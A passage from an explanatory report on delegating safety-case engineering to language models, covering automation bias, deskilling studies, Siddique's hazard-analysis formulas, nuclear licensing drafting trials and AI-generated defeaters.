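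In this single case, Tan designed the framework, ran the analysis and made all the engineering judgements, and no independent engineer reviewed the work. Tan reports one run with one model, and there was no comparable manual analysis, so the case can't show whether the framework saves time or catches more mistakes. It does show that an engineer can apply the framework to a real analysis, and that setting the rules beforehand can prevent a decision from being based on a favourable number alone.

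### What engineers learn by doing the work

Tan's questions are mostly about whether a company can accept a model's output. Robin Bloomfield, a safety researcher at City St George's, University of London, and co-author of the Assurance 2.0 manifesto, worries instead about what happens to the engineer whose work the model now does.

In the 2025 talk, Bloomfield distinguished between struggle that helps people produce a good safety case and struggle that hinders them. Working out what the car will do when low sun blinds the new camera is probably the first kind for Pettifer, because she ends up understanding the system better. Renumbering two hundred cross-references is the second kind. Automating the renumbering makes her more efficient. Automating the reasoning about the sun may too, but it can leave her understanding the system less well.

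In *Understanding*, Bloomfield (2026) argues that companies should judge automation by its effect on understanding as well as on efficiency. A tool that helps people write arguments faster might do more harm than good if reviewers become less able to challenge them, even if every document is formally correct. People may not notice this, because they tend to believe they understand a complex system until somebody asks them to explain it step by step, and a fluent draft could easily strengthen that belief.

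If Bloomfield is right, being able to check a model's work isn't a sufficient reason to delegate a task to it. Checking can catch errors in the document, but it doesn't give the dutyholder the understanding needed to own the safety case.

The argument is plausible, but there is little direct evidence for it in safety engineering, and Bloomfield describes the work as preliminary. The closest experiments come from other fields. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 software developers to complete two short tasks with a code library that was new to them. Half had an assistant built on GPT-4o. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI.

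Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, reports that the developers with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, while the others averaged 67%. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, which is worrying if engineers are expected to catch a model's mistakes. The group with the assistant finished about two minutes sooner, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Scores seemed to depend on how people used the assistant. Four developers handed over all the coding and averaged 39%. Seven others asked it only conceptual questions, wrote the code themselves and averaged 65%, about the same as the people without AI. These groups are too small to show that the type of use caused the difference.

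GPT-4o is now an old model, but a trial with a newer one had a similar result. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people worked on 15 fraction problems, and some of them could ask GPT-5 for help with the first 12. On the last three, which everyone did without help, the people who had been able to use GPT-5 did worse and gave up more readily than those who had worked alone throughout. Better models may not remove the problem, since a more reliable assistant gives people less reason to work things out for themselves.

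Neither experiment shows that experienced engineers lose skills over months or years. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) says the same of the research in general and mentions an earlier study in which people benefited from AI help and showed no decline afterwards. AI might improve understanding if engineers use it to question their own work. Bloomfield found dialogue with ChatGPT and Gemini Pro useful for looking for defeaters, though it could displace real thinking and was "somewhat addictive".

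Still, the evidence is strong enough to justify some caution. A company that keeps a task it could have delegated loses only some hours, but if it delegates a task its engineers needed to do, it may not find out until one of them has to make a decision about a system that nobody fully understands. Bloomfield suggests finding out sooner by taking the AI away and checking whether the reviewer can still defend the reasoning.

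### Sorting the tasks in the braking example

Bloomfield's concern fits under question 3 of Tan's framework, on whether the organisation permits a model's output to become the finished item. Tan leaves this to the organisation's judgement. A company can answer no because its engineers need to do the work themselves. The unit then goes to regime C, with the model advising, even if a sound checker exists.

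The table applies this to eight of Ardley's tasks. The second column gives the regime if Ardley cares only about whether it can accept the output, and the third gives the regime if Ardley also cares about what its engineers learn.

| Task | Acceptance only | With understanding | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculate detection accuracy from the new test results | D | D | Ardley already has a validated script for this. |
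| Write simulator scenarios to cover an approved list of conditions | A | A | Software can confirm that each scenario runs and that no combination is missing. |
| Mark the pedestrians in thousands of test images | B | B | People can check a large enough sample, and an engineer learns little after the first few hundred images. |
| Match each safety requirement to tests of the new camera | A | C, model advises | Software could check the matches, but making them shows Pettifer where the evidence is thin. |
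| Find the parts of the old case that the new camera affects | C, model drafts | C, model drafts | A model can reread everything, but no software can confirm that its list is complete. |
| Look for hazards that the new camera creates | C, model drafts | C, model advises | Nobody has a full list to check against, and the team must understand a hazard to control it. |
| Argue that the new camera detects pedestrians well enough | C, model drafts | C, model advises | Pettifer has to explain this argument and defend it. |
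| Decide whether to sign the revised case | C, model advises | E | Owen Tarrant, the approver, should form his own view from the case and the independent assessment. |

Matching requirements to tests is the clearest example of a task that should stay with a person even though software can check the result. Suppose Ardley's rule is that every requirement needs at least one successful test on the new camera, under the conditions specified in the requirement. A model could search thousands of test records and produce a set of matches, and software could confirm that they satisfy the rule. Pettifer would then see a complete table and move on. If she made the matches herself, she might notice that forty tests cover a pedestrian crossing in daylight and only one covers a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van. Either set of matches would pass the check, and Ardley can still run the software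 on hers.

Another company could reasonably choose differently, because the choice depends on who is doing the work. A team that has changed cameras ten times may learn nothing from an eleventh set of matches, while one with several new engineers may want them to do even the accuracy calculation by hand once. Ardley should therefore revisit its choice when people leave as well as when models improve.

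Hazard analysis is harder to assign because some of it can be checked. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for STPA, a method in which analysts consider four ways each command in a system could be unsafe, such as coming at the wrong moment or not at all. The tool creates a blank entry for each pairing of a command with one of the four ways, and the model has to fill it in or justify leaving it out. So the model couldn't simply skip the case of a brake command that comes when it shouldn't.

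However, the model also drafts the list of commands and the parts of the system that issue them. If it overlooks the part of Ardley's software that rejects unfamiliar images, the tool creates no entries for that part, and the analysis still looks complete. The entries it does create can also be wrong. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) explains that nobody can write an answer key for their content because the severity of a failure depends on the setting, no one can verify before a system enters service that the analysis found everything, and competent engineers legitimately disagree.

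Ardley can therefore let software enforce the structure of the analysis, but its engineers must think through the hazards on their own. A model may well suggest some that they missed. Its suggestions could also steer them away from hazards they would have found alone, so Ardley has to decide when the engineers should see the model's list.

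## Choosing whether the engineer or the model works first

A model's list of hazards can steer engineers away from hazards that aren't on it, an effect that Umair Siddique, an independent researcher, calls the "competence shadow". In March 2026, Siddique published formulas for estimating the size of this effect and argued that whether AI improves or degrades a safety analysis depends on how engineers use it, not on how capable it is. The idea is plausible, but some of the numbers are wrong, and most of the evidence comes from medicine and consulting.

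### How a draft narrows the search

Siddique divides competence in safety engineering into five dimensions:

- domain knowledge, meaning how the system works and how failures spread through it
- standards expertise, meaning what the standards and approval procedures require
- operational experience of how systems fail in practice
- contextual understanding of how the setting and the people in it change the severity of a failure
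- judgement about risk, which people develop by comparing their predictions with what happened

Siddique scores these separately because few people are strong in all five. Someone may know ISO 26262 thoroughly but not understand vehicle controls well enough to recognise a new kind of failure. A team can cover the gaps by combining people with different strengths. In Siddique's view, language models are good at work that depends on standards and documentation, but lack operational experience, context and judgement. Giving a model more documents wouldn't supply these, because people gain them from the consequences of their own predictions.

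A gap in the model's competence can then become a gap in the engineer's search. Suppose a model gives Joan Pettifer of Ardley Motors a list of hazards for the new camera, sorted by what can go wrong with the image, such as glare, fog and motion blur. Siddique describes four mechanisms that could lead her to miss something:

- The list frames what counts as a hazard. Pettifer can easily add heavy rain to it, but she is less likely to think of a garage that replaces the windscreen and leaves the camera slightly out of line.
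- Checking the entries takes attention away from looking for others. Checking is a finite job with visible progress, while searching is open-ended. Siddique estimates that engineers spend 60 to 70% of their effort on checking.
- If Pettifer does think of the windscreen, its absence from the list may make her doubt herself and drop it.
- Her manager sees that the model took only minutes, and cuts the time for the analysis from 40 hours to 24.

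Siddique multiplies these effects together, because each one reduces whatever ability the others have left.

### Four arrangements and their formulas

Each of Siddique's formulas estimates Q, the share of all safety issues that the final analysis identifies. One person working alone would find a share q_h, and the AI working alone would find a share q_AI. In the worked example, q_h is 85% and q_AI is 65%.

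**The AI drafts and people review.** Siddique considers this the usual arrangement. For k reviewers, the formula is:

Q = q_AI + (1 − q_AI) × [1 − (1 − α × β × η × γ × q_h)^k]

Each Greek letter stands for one of the four mechanisms. α is the share of possible issues that the reviewer can still readily think of, β is the share of effort left for independent searching, η is the share of findings absent from the AI's list that the reviewer keeps, and γ is the share of the original time that remains. Siddique sets them at 0.8, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.6 respectively. Their product is 0.1008, so a reviewer keeps only about a tenth of their normal ability to find what the AI missed.

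If there are 100 issues, the AI finds 65. A reviewer at full ability would find about 30 of the other 35, for a total of 95. The reviewer in the example finds only three of those 35, so the total is 68, which is 17 fewer than the 85 the same person would have found alone.

**People and the AI work independently, and a lead analyst combines the results.** Nobody sees the AI's list during the analysis, so it can't frame the search, take up attention or undermine anyone's confidence. For k human analysts:

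Q = 1 − ρ × q_shared − (1 − ρ) × (1 − q_h)^k × (1 − q_AI)

Here ρ is how much the analysts and the AI tend to miss the same things, and q_shared is the probability of a shared blind spot. With three analysts, ρ = 0.3 and q_shared = 0.4, the result is 88%.

**The AI does only auxiliary tasks.** It might format the document, fill in templates or check cross-references to standards, while people do all the safety reasoning:

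Q = q_h × (1 − ε × δ)

ε is the probability that some of the reasoning slips into the AI's tasks, and δ is the share of issues this would affect. Siddique uses 0.03 and 0.5, which gives 84%. The AI adds no findings, so this arrangement can never beat the unaided engineer. Its benefit is a saving of time, which Siddique puts at 30% of the auxiliary work.

**The engineer works first, then the AI looks for gaps.** The formula is:

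Q = q_h + (1 − q_h) × η_accept × (1 − ρ_rev) × q_AI

η_accept is the share of the AI's new findings that the engineer accepts. ρ_rev is the extent to which seeing the engineer's analysis restricts the AI's own search. At 0.7 and 0.3, the AI adds about five of the 15 issues the engineer missed, and the result is 90%.

### Checking the results

Siddique states that the values for the mechanisms are illustrative and that nobody has measured them in safety engineering. The percentages therefore aren't forecasts. They also change a good deal under different assumptions, as a recalculation shows:

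| Arrangement | Siddique's result | Assumption to change | New result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI drafts, one person reviews | 68% | Give the reviewer the full time instead of 60% | 70.0% |
| Independent work, then synthesis | 88% | Use one analyst instead of three | 84.3% |
| AI does auxiliary tasks only | 84% | Raise the chance of a boundary error from 3% to 15% | 78.6% |
| Engineer first, then AI | 90% | Give the engineer only 60% of the time | 66.6% |

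Siddique also gives a condition for draft-then-review to do no harm, meaning that the result is at least as good as one unaided person's. With s for the product of the four mechanisms, the condition is:

q_AI ≥ q_h × (1 − s) / (1 − s × q_h)

The paper gives the answer as 74%, but the formula gives 0.85 × 0.8992 / 0.91432, or 83.6%. The AI therefore has to be nearly as good as the engineer, which makes sense if the reviewer adds almost nothing. It never has to be better than the engineer, because the formula assumes that reviewers keep every correct finding in the draft. An AI that finds 85% of the issues would make draft-then-review harmless even if the reviewer contributed nothing, so capability matters, despite Siddique's claim that only how the AI is used does.

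The same condition can do without the four unmeasured values. Draft-then-review does no harm if the reviewer finds at least this share of what the AI missed:

(q_h − q_AI) / (1 − q_AI)

This is 57% for an AI that finds 65%, but only 25% for one that finds 80%. The reviewer in Siddique's example finds about 9%, well short of both, but a moderately alert reviewer with a good model could find enough.

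The AI contributes very little to the 88% for independent work. The three analysts find 87.9% with the AI, and would find 87.8% without it if the term for shared blind spots stayed the same. Nearly all the improvement over one person comes from the two extra people. With a single analyst, the AI's help isn't enough to reach the unaided baseline of 85%.

That last comparison slightly understates what the AI adds. The formula for independent work subtracts 12 percentage points for shared blind spots, but the 85% baseline doesn't. By the same formula, one analyst with no AI would find 77.5%, so the AI adds almost seven points. A company with one safety engineer would gain much more from an independent AI analysis than a company with three. The other formulas don't subtract anything for shared blind spots, which makes it hard to compare the arrangements at all.

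Putting the engineer first has a different weakness, because it depends on the engineer having enough time. Siddique says that time pressure affects the engineer's initial analysis, but leaves it out of the formula. If the company cuts the engineer's time by 40%, as in the draft-then-review example, and ability falls in proportion, an engineer who works first does slightly worse than one who reviews a draft. Even a cut of about 8% cancels the benefit of the AI's later suggestions. If Ardley wants Pettifer to work first, it can't also plan on the hours that a model's draft would have saved.

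All four formulas count a missed fatal hazard the same as a missed minor one. They also leave out false findings, which reviewers have to spend time rejecting. A company can still use the formulas to decide what to measure, but not to determine which arrangement is best.

### How much an AI draft finds

The assumption that an AI finds 65% is close to one measurement. *Structured Document Generation for Industrial Equipment* reports that a system for writing failure mode tables, which list the ways each part of a machine can fail and the effects, produced 66.9% of the expected entries (a recall of 0.669). At that level, draft-then-review would fail Siddique's condition by a wide margin.

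Other published figures measure accuracy rather than completeness. A short list could be entirely accurate and still omit most of the failures. Diwakaruni and Krishnamurthy, in *AI Powered Failure Mode and Effect Analysis in Safety Critical Industry*, report an accuracy of 70 to 90% for the same kind of analysis, with people validating the output. *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026) looked at HAZOP, a method that searches a process plant for deviations such as too little flow or too much pressure. Only 19 to 37% of the scenarios that the language models produced were semantically valid. A reviewer would spend most of their time rejecting entries, which is the diversion of attention that Siddique describes.

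These figures may already be too low for the models of December 2026. Siddique complained that safety engineering had no benchmark like those for software. *SAFARI* (September 2026) now tests several frontier models on real hazard analyses from industry, including how they rate severity, exposure and controllability. A benchmark like this can help a company estimate q_AI, but not the reviewer's part of the formula, which depends on what people do after reading the draft.

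### Evidence that people follow the machine

Siddique relies partly on a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*. According to Siddique, the review established that automation bias comes from how people allocate attention, not merely from carelessness. If so, telling Pettifer to be careful won't help much, but changing what she sees and when she sees it might.

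*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms. The radiologists believed that an AI product had suggested a rating for each mammogram, but the researchers had simulated the product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

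Experience therefore reduced the effect without removing it. The study used no model, so the result doesn't depend on a model's age, but the high error rate and artificial setting make the exact figures a poor guide to practice. The radiologists could also have questioned the wrong answer in front of them, whereas Pettifer would see a list of reasonable hazards with nothing to show that one was missing.

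Wrong advice can be worse than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnosis study with 223 healthcare professionals, in which correct AI support improved decisions but incorrect support made people less accurate than they were without AI. It also reports that people defer more when an output is hard to check, and that the AI's explanations don't consistently help and can increase trust in a wrong answer. Asking a model to justify each hazard on its list may therefore make the list more convincing without improving the review.

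The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions in an annotation task. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra work, or if they had a favourable view of AI. A hazard analysis tool could easily have the same effect if an engineer can accept an entry with one click but must fill in six fields to add a new one.

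The best-known evidence comes from an experiment with 758 management consultants at Boston Consulting Group. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* reports that the experiment used GPT-4 in June 2023, when it was the most capable model available. The designers chose one task because GPT-4 was likely to get it wrong. Consultants used a spreadsheet and interview notes to identify which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. The spreadsheet was misleading unless they also noticed certain details in the notes.

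Of the consultants who worked without AI, 84.5% chose the right brand, compared with 70.6% of those who used GPT-4 and 60% of those who also had an introduction to writing prompts. Graders who didn't know the right answer rated the AI-assisted recommendations as more coherent and persuasive, even when they were wrong. A different group of consultants worked faster and produced better work with GPT-4 on 18 other tasks that suited it.

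This experiment varied access to GPT-4 and training in its use, not the order of work, so it isn't direct evidence that the collaboration structure determines whether AI helps or harms, although Siddique says it is. A current model might also solve the brand problem easily. The persuasiveness of the wrong answers is more worrying for safety cases, since a better model's mistakes are unlikely to be less persuasive.

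### Experiments on the order of work

In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tested the order directly. Between December 2024 and January 2025, they gave 70 American doctors a set of diagnostic cases and a version of GPT-4 customised to compare its reasoning with theirs. One group could use the AI from the start. The other wrote down their own answers first, consulted the AI, and then kept or revised those answers.

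Doctors scored 75% on average without AI, 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second. The difference between 85% and 82% could easily be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and the next steps for the patient, though, the group that saw the AI's opinion first scored about 9% better.

The trial doesn't contradict Siddique's formula, although its result looks very different from Siddique's example, in which the two orders are 22 points apart. In the formula, letting the AI go first does no harm if the AI is at least as good as the person, and GPT-4 alone averaged 87%, well above the unaided doctors. The trial would have been a harder test of the formula if the AI had been worse than the doctors, since Siddique assumes that the AI is weaker than the person in safety analysis.

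The trial also showed that a model can be influenced by the person. Everett and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answers. In a sample of 58 cases, its diagnoses included all three of the doctor's in 48% of the cases where it had seen them, but in 3% of those where it hadn't. A newer model might follow the instruction better, but it is safer not to show the model the engineer's answers until it has finished its own.

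*Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering* (Broccia, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment in engineering. In May 2025, 34 computer engineering students inspected requirements documents for two simple video games and marked signs of poor quality, such as ambiguity or contradictory numbers. Each student inspected one document with ChatGPT, using models from the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families, and the other without it.

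In Broccia and colleagues' study, students scored about eight points lower with ChatGPT on a measure that combines the share of real problems they found with the share of their findings that were real. They took about as long either way. Students tended to do better in the second session, by about 12 points if they had started without ChatGPT and by six or seven if they had started with it. The uncertainty ranges for the main result overlap, so the eight-point difference isn't conclusive. The students were also novices, so the results are less informative about experienced safety engineers. The smaller improvement among those who started with ChatGPT fits Bloomfield's concern that engineers understand less when a model does the work.

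No published experiment appears to have compared Siddique's four arrangements by having engineers carry out a hazard analysis. Much of the work so far studies what a model can produce. For example, *AI-assisted HAZOP* (Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2025) investigated whether careful prompting could make a model useful in the early stages of a HAZOP on a portable water production system. Even a good result would not show what an engineer overlooks after reading the model's output.

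One tool has been compared with experts. *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification* describes a process in which a language model helps to write a description of the system, engineers review the description, and the model then proposes hazards. In a limited manufacturing example, this process identified hazards better than an ordinary chatbot and took less effort than a traditional workshop, but the results were less complete than those of experts working without AI. Siddique would expect this shortfall when the AI proposes and people review, although a single example can't show whether the review or the model caused it.

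Putting the engineer first also assumes the AI can usefully challenge their work, which is uncertain. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) tested three AI products on reviewing changes to instruction files, which tell AI agents how to behave. Human reviewers had raised 1,912 concerns that experts judged valid. OpenCode raised 3.9% of them, Claude 3.2% and Codex 1.3%.

A challenger doesn't have to repeat what people already noticed, so a small overlap between AI and human comments could be an advantage. But only 5% of the AI comments concerned something missing, compared with about 25% of the human comments, and the AI reviewers commented on formatting far more often than people did. Instruction files are very different from hazard analyses, but an AI that mostly tidies existing text would add little to Pettifer's list.

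### When the model can go first

Letting the model draft first is most reasonable when the model would find at least as much as the engineer. This is more likely for tasks that people do badly, such as rereading the whole old safety case for passages the new camera affects. Pettifer may well miss more passages by searching unaided than by reviewing a model's list.

Letting the model draft first is also reasonable when people have already settled the content. If Pettifer gives the model an approved list of hazards to put into Ardley's standard template, she can compare the result with the list line by line to see whether anything is missing. It is also reasonable when a separate team has already searched for hazards without seeing the draft, or when an omission would lead only to some rework.

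The search for new hazards meets none of these conditions, unless Ardley has good evidence that its model is as thorough as its engineers. Pettifer and a colleague should therefore each write a list before they see the model's. Someone else can give the model the design documents, without either list, and save the output unread. The three lists can then be combined, and the model can search again using the combined list. This takes more work than reviewing a draft, but it keeps the engineers' first search and the model's from influencing each other.

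If Ardley can't spare the time for that, a weaker precaution is to have the tool ask what it missed. Tetteh and colleagues instruct their hazard analysis assistant to stop after each major section and ask the engineer what to add, remove or explain further. They also instruct it to name areas where it may have overlooked hazards. This should turn some of the engineer's attention back to searching for hazards, though by then the engineer has already read the tool's list.

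Ardley could also measure the effect on its own staff. The model would draft a hazard analysis for an older car whose hazards the company now knows well, and engineers who never worked on that car would review the draft. Other engineers would analyse the same car without the draft. If the model finds 65% of the known hazards and the unaided engineers find 85%, the reviewers would have to find at least 57% of the hazards the model missed to match the unaided engineers. A trial with six or eight engineers couldn't distinguish 57% from 50%, but it could probably show whether the reviewers' rate was close to the 9% in Siddique's example.

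## What trials of drafting, challenging and updating have found

Few companies have published a measurement like the one Ardley could make on its own staff. Most published trials cover what a model produced and how long it took. Only some cover how much of the output engineers kept, and hardly any cover what the model left out.

### A licence chapter in a day

The most ambitious claim about drafting comes from a US Department of Energy demonstration in March 2026, in which Everstar's tool, Gordian, produced 208 pages of a licence application in about a day. Gordian mostly converted safety work people had already done. It started from a preliminary safety analysis of a generic high-temperature gas reactor, in the form the department requires before it authorises a demonstration reactor. According to the Department of Energy (2026), Gordian turned this analysis into sections equivalent to an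 NRC application for a commercial reactor.

The tool also had a safety analysis of the Idaho National Laboratory site and one of a test facility for very small reactors. According to Nuclear News, subject-matter experts had written all three documents. Gordian uses retrieval-augmented generation, which means it searches its sources for relevant passages and gives them to a language model, which writes from them and cites them. Experts also wrote instructions for each step, which set out the requirements for every section, limited the model to statements it could cite and explained how it should check its own output. So people had analysed the hazards, supplied the sources and specified the contents before the one day began. Neither the department nor Nuclear News names the language model inside Gordian, so it is hard to say how a newer one would compare.

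Gordian flagged information that an NRC application needs but the source documents lacked. This may be the most useful part of the result, because the list of gaps shows an engineer where to start. The missing information also left the draft incomplete. A department spokesperson attributed this to the preliminary analysis rather than the tool, which seems fair, but an incomplete draft is hard to compare with what a team would typically produce in four to six weeks. A team might have filled some of the gaps by asking the designers, and the department doesn't say whether its estimate allows for that.

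The tool also had some trouble distinguishing safety limits from operating ranges. For example, a component might have a safety limit of 900 degrees and a normal operating range of 700 to 750. A draft that gave 900 as the top of the operating range would let operators run the plant with no margin. Both numbers would be in the source documents and correctly cited, so a reviewer who only checked that the citations were real would miss the mistake. Even converting a document from one format to another therefore needs somebody who understands the plant.

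According to the department, an expert evaluated the draft for accuracy, missing information, consistency, grammar and structure, and found it rigorous. Neither account names the expert or gives the number of errors or the time the evaluation took. Without the review time, outsiders cannot calculate how much time the tool saved. If an engineer spent 20 minutes on each page, including opening the references, the 208 pages would take about 69 hours, or nearly two working weeks. That could still be a good saving on four to six weeks of a team's time, but a smaller one than the one-day figure suggests.

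The department plans to have AI tools write first drafts and experts refine and review them. Siddique expects people to overlook the most under this arrangement. The department also plans a tool to record and resolve discrepancies, an AI reviewer to compare drafts with NRC guidance, and a pilot that uses approved safety analyses from willing companies.

### Where the 50 percent comes from

In the same announcement, the department cites a study by the National Reactor Innovation Center, a programme it funds at the Idaho laboratory, on AI's potential to cut both writing time and regulatory review by as much as 50%. Sinha Roy, Petrovic and colleagues (2026) make this claim for the centre in almost the same words in *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis*. But their paper is a plan for a trial and has no results, so the 50% is a hope about what the trial might support.

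Sinha Roy and colleagues note that the NRC spent more than 250,000 staff hours on an application from the reactor company NuScale and covered about two million pages in its review. There is time to save, but a quicker first draft won't reduce the regulator's hours unless it is also easier to review.

The planned trial would be much more informative than the 208 pages. A Microsoft tool, using a model such as GPT-4o, would write a preliminary safety analysis for the small-reactor test facility. The department has already approved an analysis for this facility, so the draft can be compared with it. Safety analysts who did not work on the approved version would score the draft on criteria including accuracy, completeness and consistency. The team would also generate sections more than once to see whether the content stays the same. Later, department staff would do a mock review of a version in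 a different format.

The plan makes the tool's job easier than it would be in practice, because the team will use the approved analysis, and the people who wrote it, to decide which source documents the tool needs for each section. Someone writing about a new reactor has no approved analysis to consult. Finding out that a relevant test report exists, or that nobody did the test, can be a large part of the work.

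### Seventy thousand pages in Japan

About 100 specialists at the Japanese power company TEPCO spent several months preparing roughly 70,000 pages to restart the seventh reactor at its Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant, according to Fakti.bg's *Japan develops artificial intelligence to speed up nuclear power plant restarts*, summarising a report in the newspaper Nikkei.

On 5 October 2026, TEPCO and two technology companies, CTC and Stockmark, announced that they had installed a trial generative AI system in TEPCO's nuclear division to help prepare and check applications. Mynavi News' *CTCなど3社、原子力申請書の作成・確認を支援する生成AIシステムの有効性評価を開始* (2026) reports that an application can run to about 42,000 pages, with another 27,000 of supplementary explanation. Several departments check these repeatedly for omissions and for mismatches with related documents and drawings. At 20 minutes a page, 100 people would need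 nearly six weeks to check the whole set once.

TEPCO's system combines a language model with software that reads scanned text and images. It retrieves related passages from earlier documents and helps staff find omissions and inconsistencies as they write. People decide whether each finding is right and whether to change anything. The system runs on TEPCO's premises because the documents are confidential.

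Machines are well suited to looking for inconsistencies. If page 300 of an application gives one thickness for a wall and page 41,000 gives another, few people will remember the first figure by the time they reach the second, but anyone can confirm the mismatch in a minute by opening both pages. The system would help less if both pages gave the same wrong thickness, because an application can be consistent throughout and still not match the wall the builders built.

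The three companies only began to evaluate the system in October, so there is no evidence yet about how many omissions it catches or how many false alarms it raises. They hope to offer it to other power companies. Japan's nuclear regulator also plans to introduce AI into its reviews in stages, according to the Japan Atomic Industrial Forum (JAIF). TEPCO may therefore eventually send documents it has checked with one AI system to a regulator that uses another.

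### Whether writing the application is safety work

Sofia Guerra and Heidy Khlaaf, who support nuclear energy, think language models are a dangerous way to save this time. In the AI Now Institute's *Power Companies Are Using AI to Build Nuclear Power Plants*, Guerra says nuclear energy is safe partly "because we spend a lot of time doing the licensing", and because people study what went wrong in the past. If she is right, writing an application is part of the safety work as well as a record of it. An engineer who has to explain in writing why a valve will close may discover that nobody has tested it at the right pressure. The engineer may never work through that explanation if a tool writes a plausible one first.

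*Fission for Algorithms* (2025), which Guerra and Khlaaf also wrote, for the AI Now Institute, describes pressure to build reactors faster, some of it from AI companies that want electricity for data centres. They point to a May 2025 executive order that gave the NRC at most 18 months to make a final decision on an application for a new reactor. They worry that such measures will weaken the safety culture that the industry developed after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, including personal ownership, accountability and learning from accidents. If they are right about the pressure, companies that save time by using a model may not spend it on more careful checking.

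In its call for a ban, the AI Now Institute cites a finding that widely used models tend to overgeneralise scientific conclusions. This would be a serious fault in a safety case. For example, a model could change "the valve closed in all 40 tests below 300 degrees" to "the valve closes reliably", which reads better but leaves out the temperature. The finding comes from older models, and a company could test a current one for the same fault by giving it results with known limits.

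Practitioners reply that experts check the output and remain responsible for it. Jackson Harter, a computational scientist at the Idaho laboratory, told Cowboy State Daily that AI can take a draft perhaps 70 to 90% of the way, but that the expert then has to examine it and is "ultimately" responsible. He added that faster drafting leaves more time to develop and test the safety measures. FedScoop reports that Nicholas Buggs, the NRC's chief enterprise architect, has described a similar approach, in which subject experts are always there to validate the outputs.

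This reply settles who answers for the document, and it is consistent with what ONR expects. It doesn't fully answer Guerra's objection, which, like Bloomfield's, is about what engineers fail to learn when they only check. Harter's percentages are also impressions rather than measurements, and they would be more reassuring if the tool marked the 10 to 30% that still needed work. Laura de Sousa Oliveira, a chemist who leads a project on AI and nuclear fuel at the University of Wyoming, concedes part of Guerra's point. She told the same newspaper that she wouldn't want students to use these tools while they are still learning how the calculations work.

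Guerra's objection matters more for some documents than for others. When Gordian moved an existing analysis into the NRC's format, people had already done most of the thinking. Sinha Roy and colleagues go further and list accident analyses, along with system descriptions, among the repetitive tasks that AI can automate. Describing the same pump again is repetitive, but engineers use an accident analysis to work out what happens if the pump stops, so Guerra's objection applies to it in full.

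### Asking a model for doubts

Researchers have measured challenging more carefully than drafting. An early paper, *CoDefeater* (2024), tested whether language models could find defeaters at all, on examples such as a claim about a small drone's battery. The most useful results since have come from a group led by Torin Viger at the University of Toronto, working with the safety consultancy Critical Systems Labs and others.

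Viger, Murphy and colleagues base their method on eliminative argumentation, which treats defeaters much as Assurance 2.0 does. A language model suggests further doubts, and engineers decide what to do with each one. The team generated 171 defeaters for two industrial safety cases, one nuclear and one automotive. Viger (2025) reported in a May talk, *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*, how three reviewers rated the defeaters and how eight practitioners fared when they used the method to develop safety cases.

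Viger's examples from an adaptive cruise control system show that a useful defeater makes clear what the problem is, where it is and why it matters. "There might be an unconsidered factor somewhere" is true of every safety case and doesn't help the engineer. From a better defeater, the engineer learns that the case never considers wrong inputs from the sensors, which claim this threatens, and that the test objectives are therefore incomplete.

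About 52% of the defeaters gave concrete information on all three points. Only about 5% were beyond repair, for example because they were irrelevant or incoherent. The developers of the two cases confirmed 25% as reasonable doubts or real errors. In the separate study, practitioners added about 32% of the suggestions to their safety cases.

The developers learned something useful from roughly 43 of the 171 defeaters, and about nine were useless. Most of the other 119 or so presumably made sense but raised nothing that the developers accepted as a problem. If each defeater took 15 minutes to assess, the whole list would take about 43 hours, or one hour for each useful defeater, which is little time to spend on a reactor or a car.

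The practitioners thought the method especially useful as a check after their own first pass. About 23% of the defeaters in that study came only from people and about 30% only from the model. If these are shares of all the defeaters found, people and the model both found the remaining 47%, and that overlap gives a rough estimate of how many both missed.

Take 100 defeaters. People found 70 of them, and the model found 47 of those 70, or 67%. Suppose the model was equally good at finding the doubts that people missed. It found 30 of those, so there must have been about 45 in all, which leaves 15 that nobody found. The general formula is:

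missed by both = (found only by people × found only by the model) / found by both = 23 × 30 / 47 ≈ 15

Ecologists estimate animal populations in much the same way, by counting how many animals they catch twice. The result here is probably too low, because doubts that people struggle to see may also be hard for a model to see. The percentages are also imprecise because there were so few practitioners. A team using this method can still calculate the figure for its own case, as long as the engineers write their list before seeing the model's.

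Viger doesn't name the model in the talk. The 171 defeaters date from 2024, so a model from late 2026 might do much better, but nobody seems to have published a repeat with one. A repeat would be easy to run, since Viger and colleagues published all 171 defeaters, their own assessments and the software. Critical Systems Labs has also built defeater generation into Socrates, its tool for writing safety cases.

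The results of a repeat would still depend on who did the rating. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) cites earlier work in which two safety experts reviewed generated defeaters and agreed little about their quality. It proposes scoring them with software instead, using a smaller language model and a set of classifiers, and tries this on safety cases for a cruise control system and the Large Hadron Collider. Software can apply the same standard to every defeater, but a single score would hide any disagreement between experts about whether a doubt is serious, and that disagreement may be the most important thing for the team to discuss.

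### When a false doubt is cheap

Viger gives a reason to ask a model for doubts rather than reassurance. Suppose an engineer asks whether a car's automatic braking is safe at night, and the model answers yes, because the infrared sensors work in the dark. If the car has no infrared sensors and the engineer doesn't notice the mistake, they will wrongly believe that these sensors make the braking safe at night.

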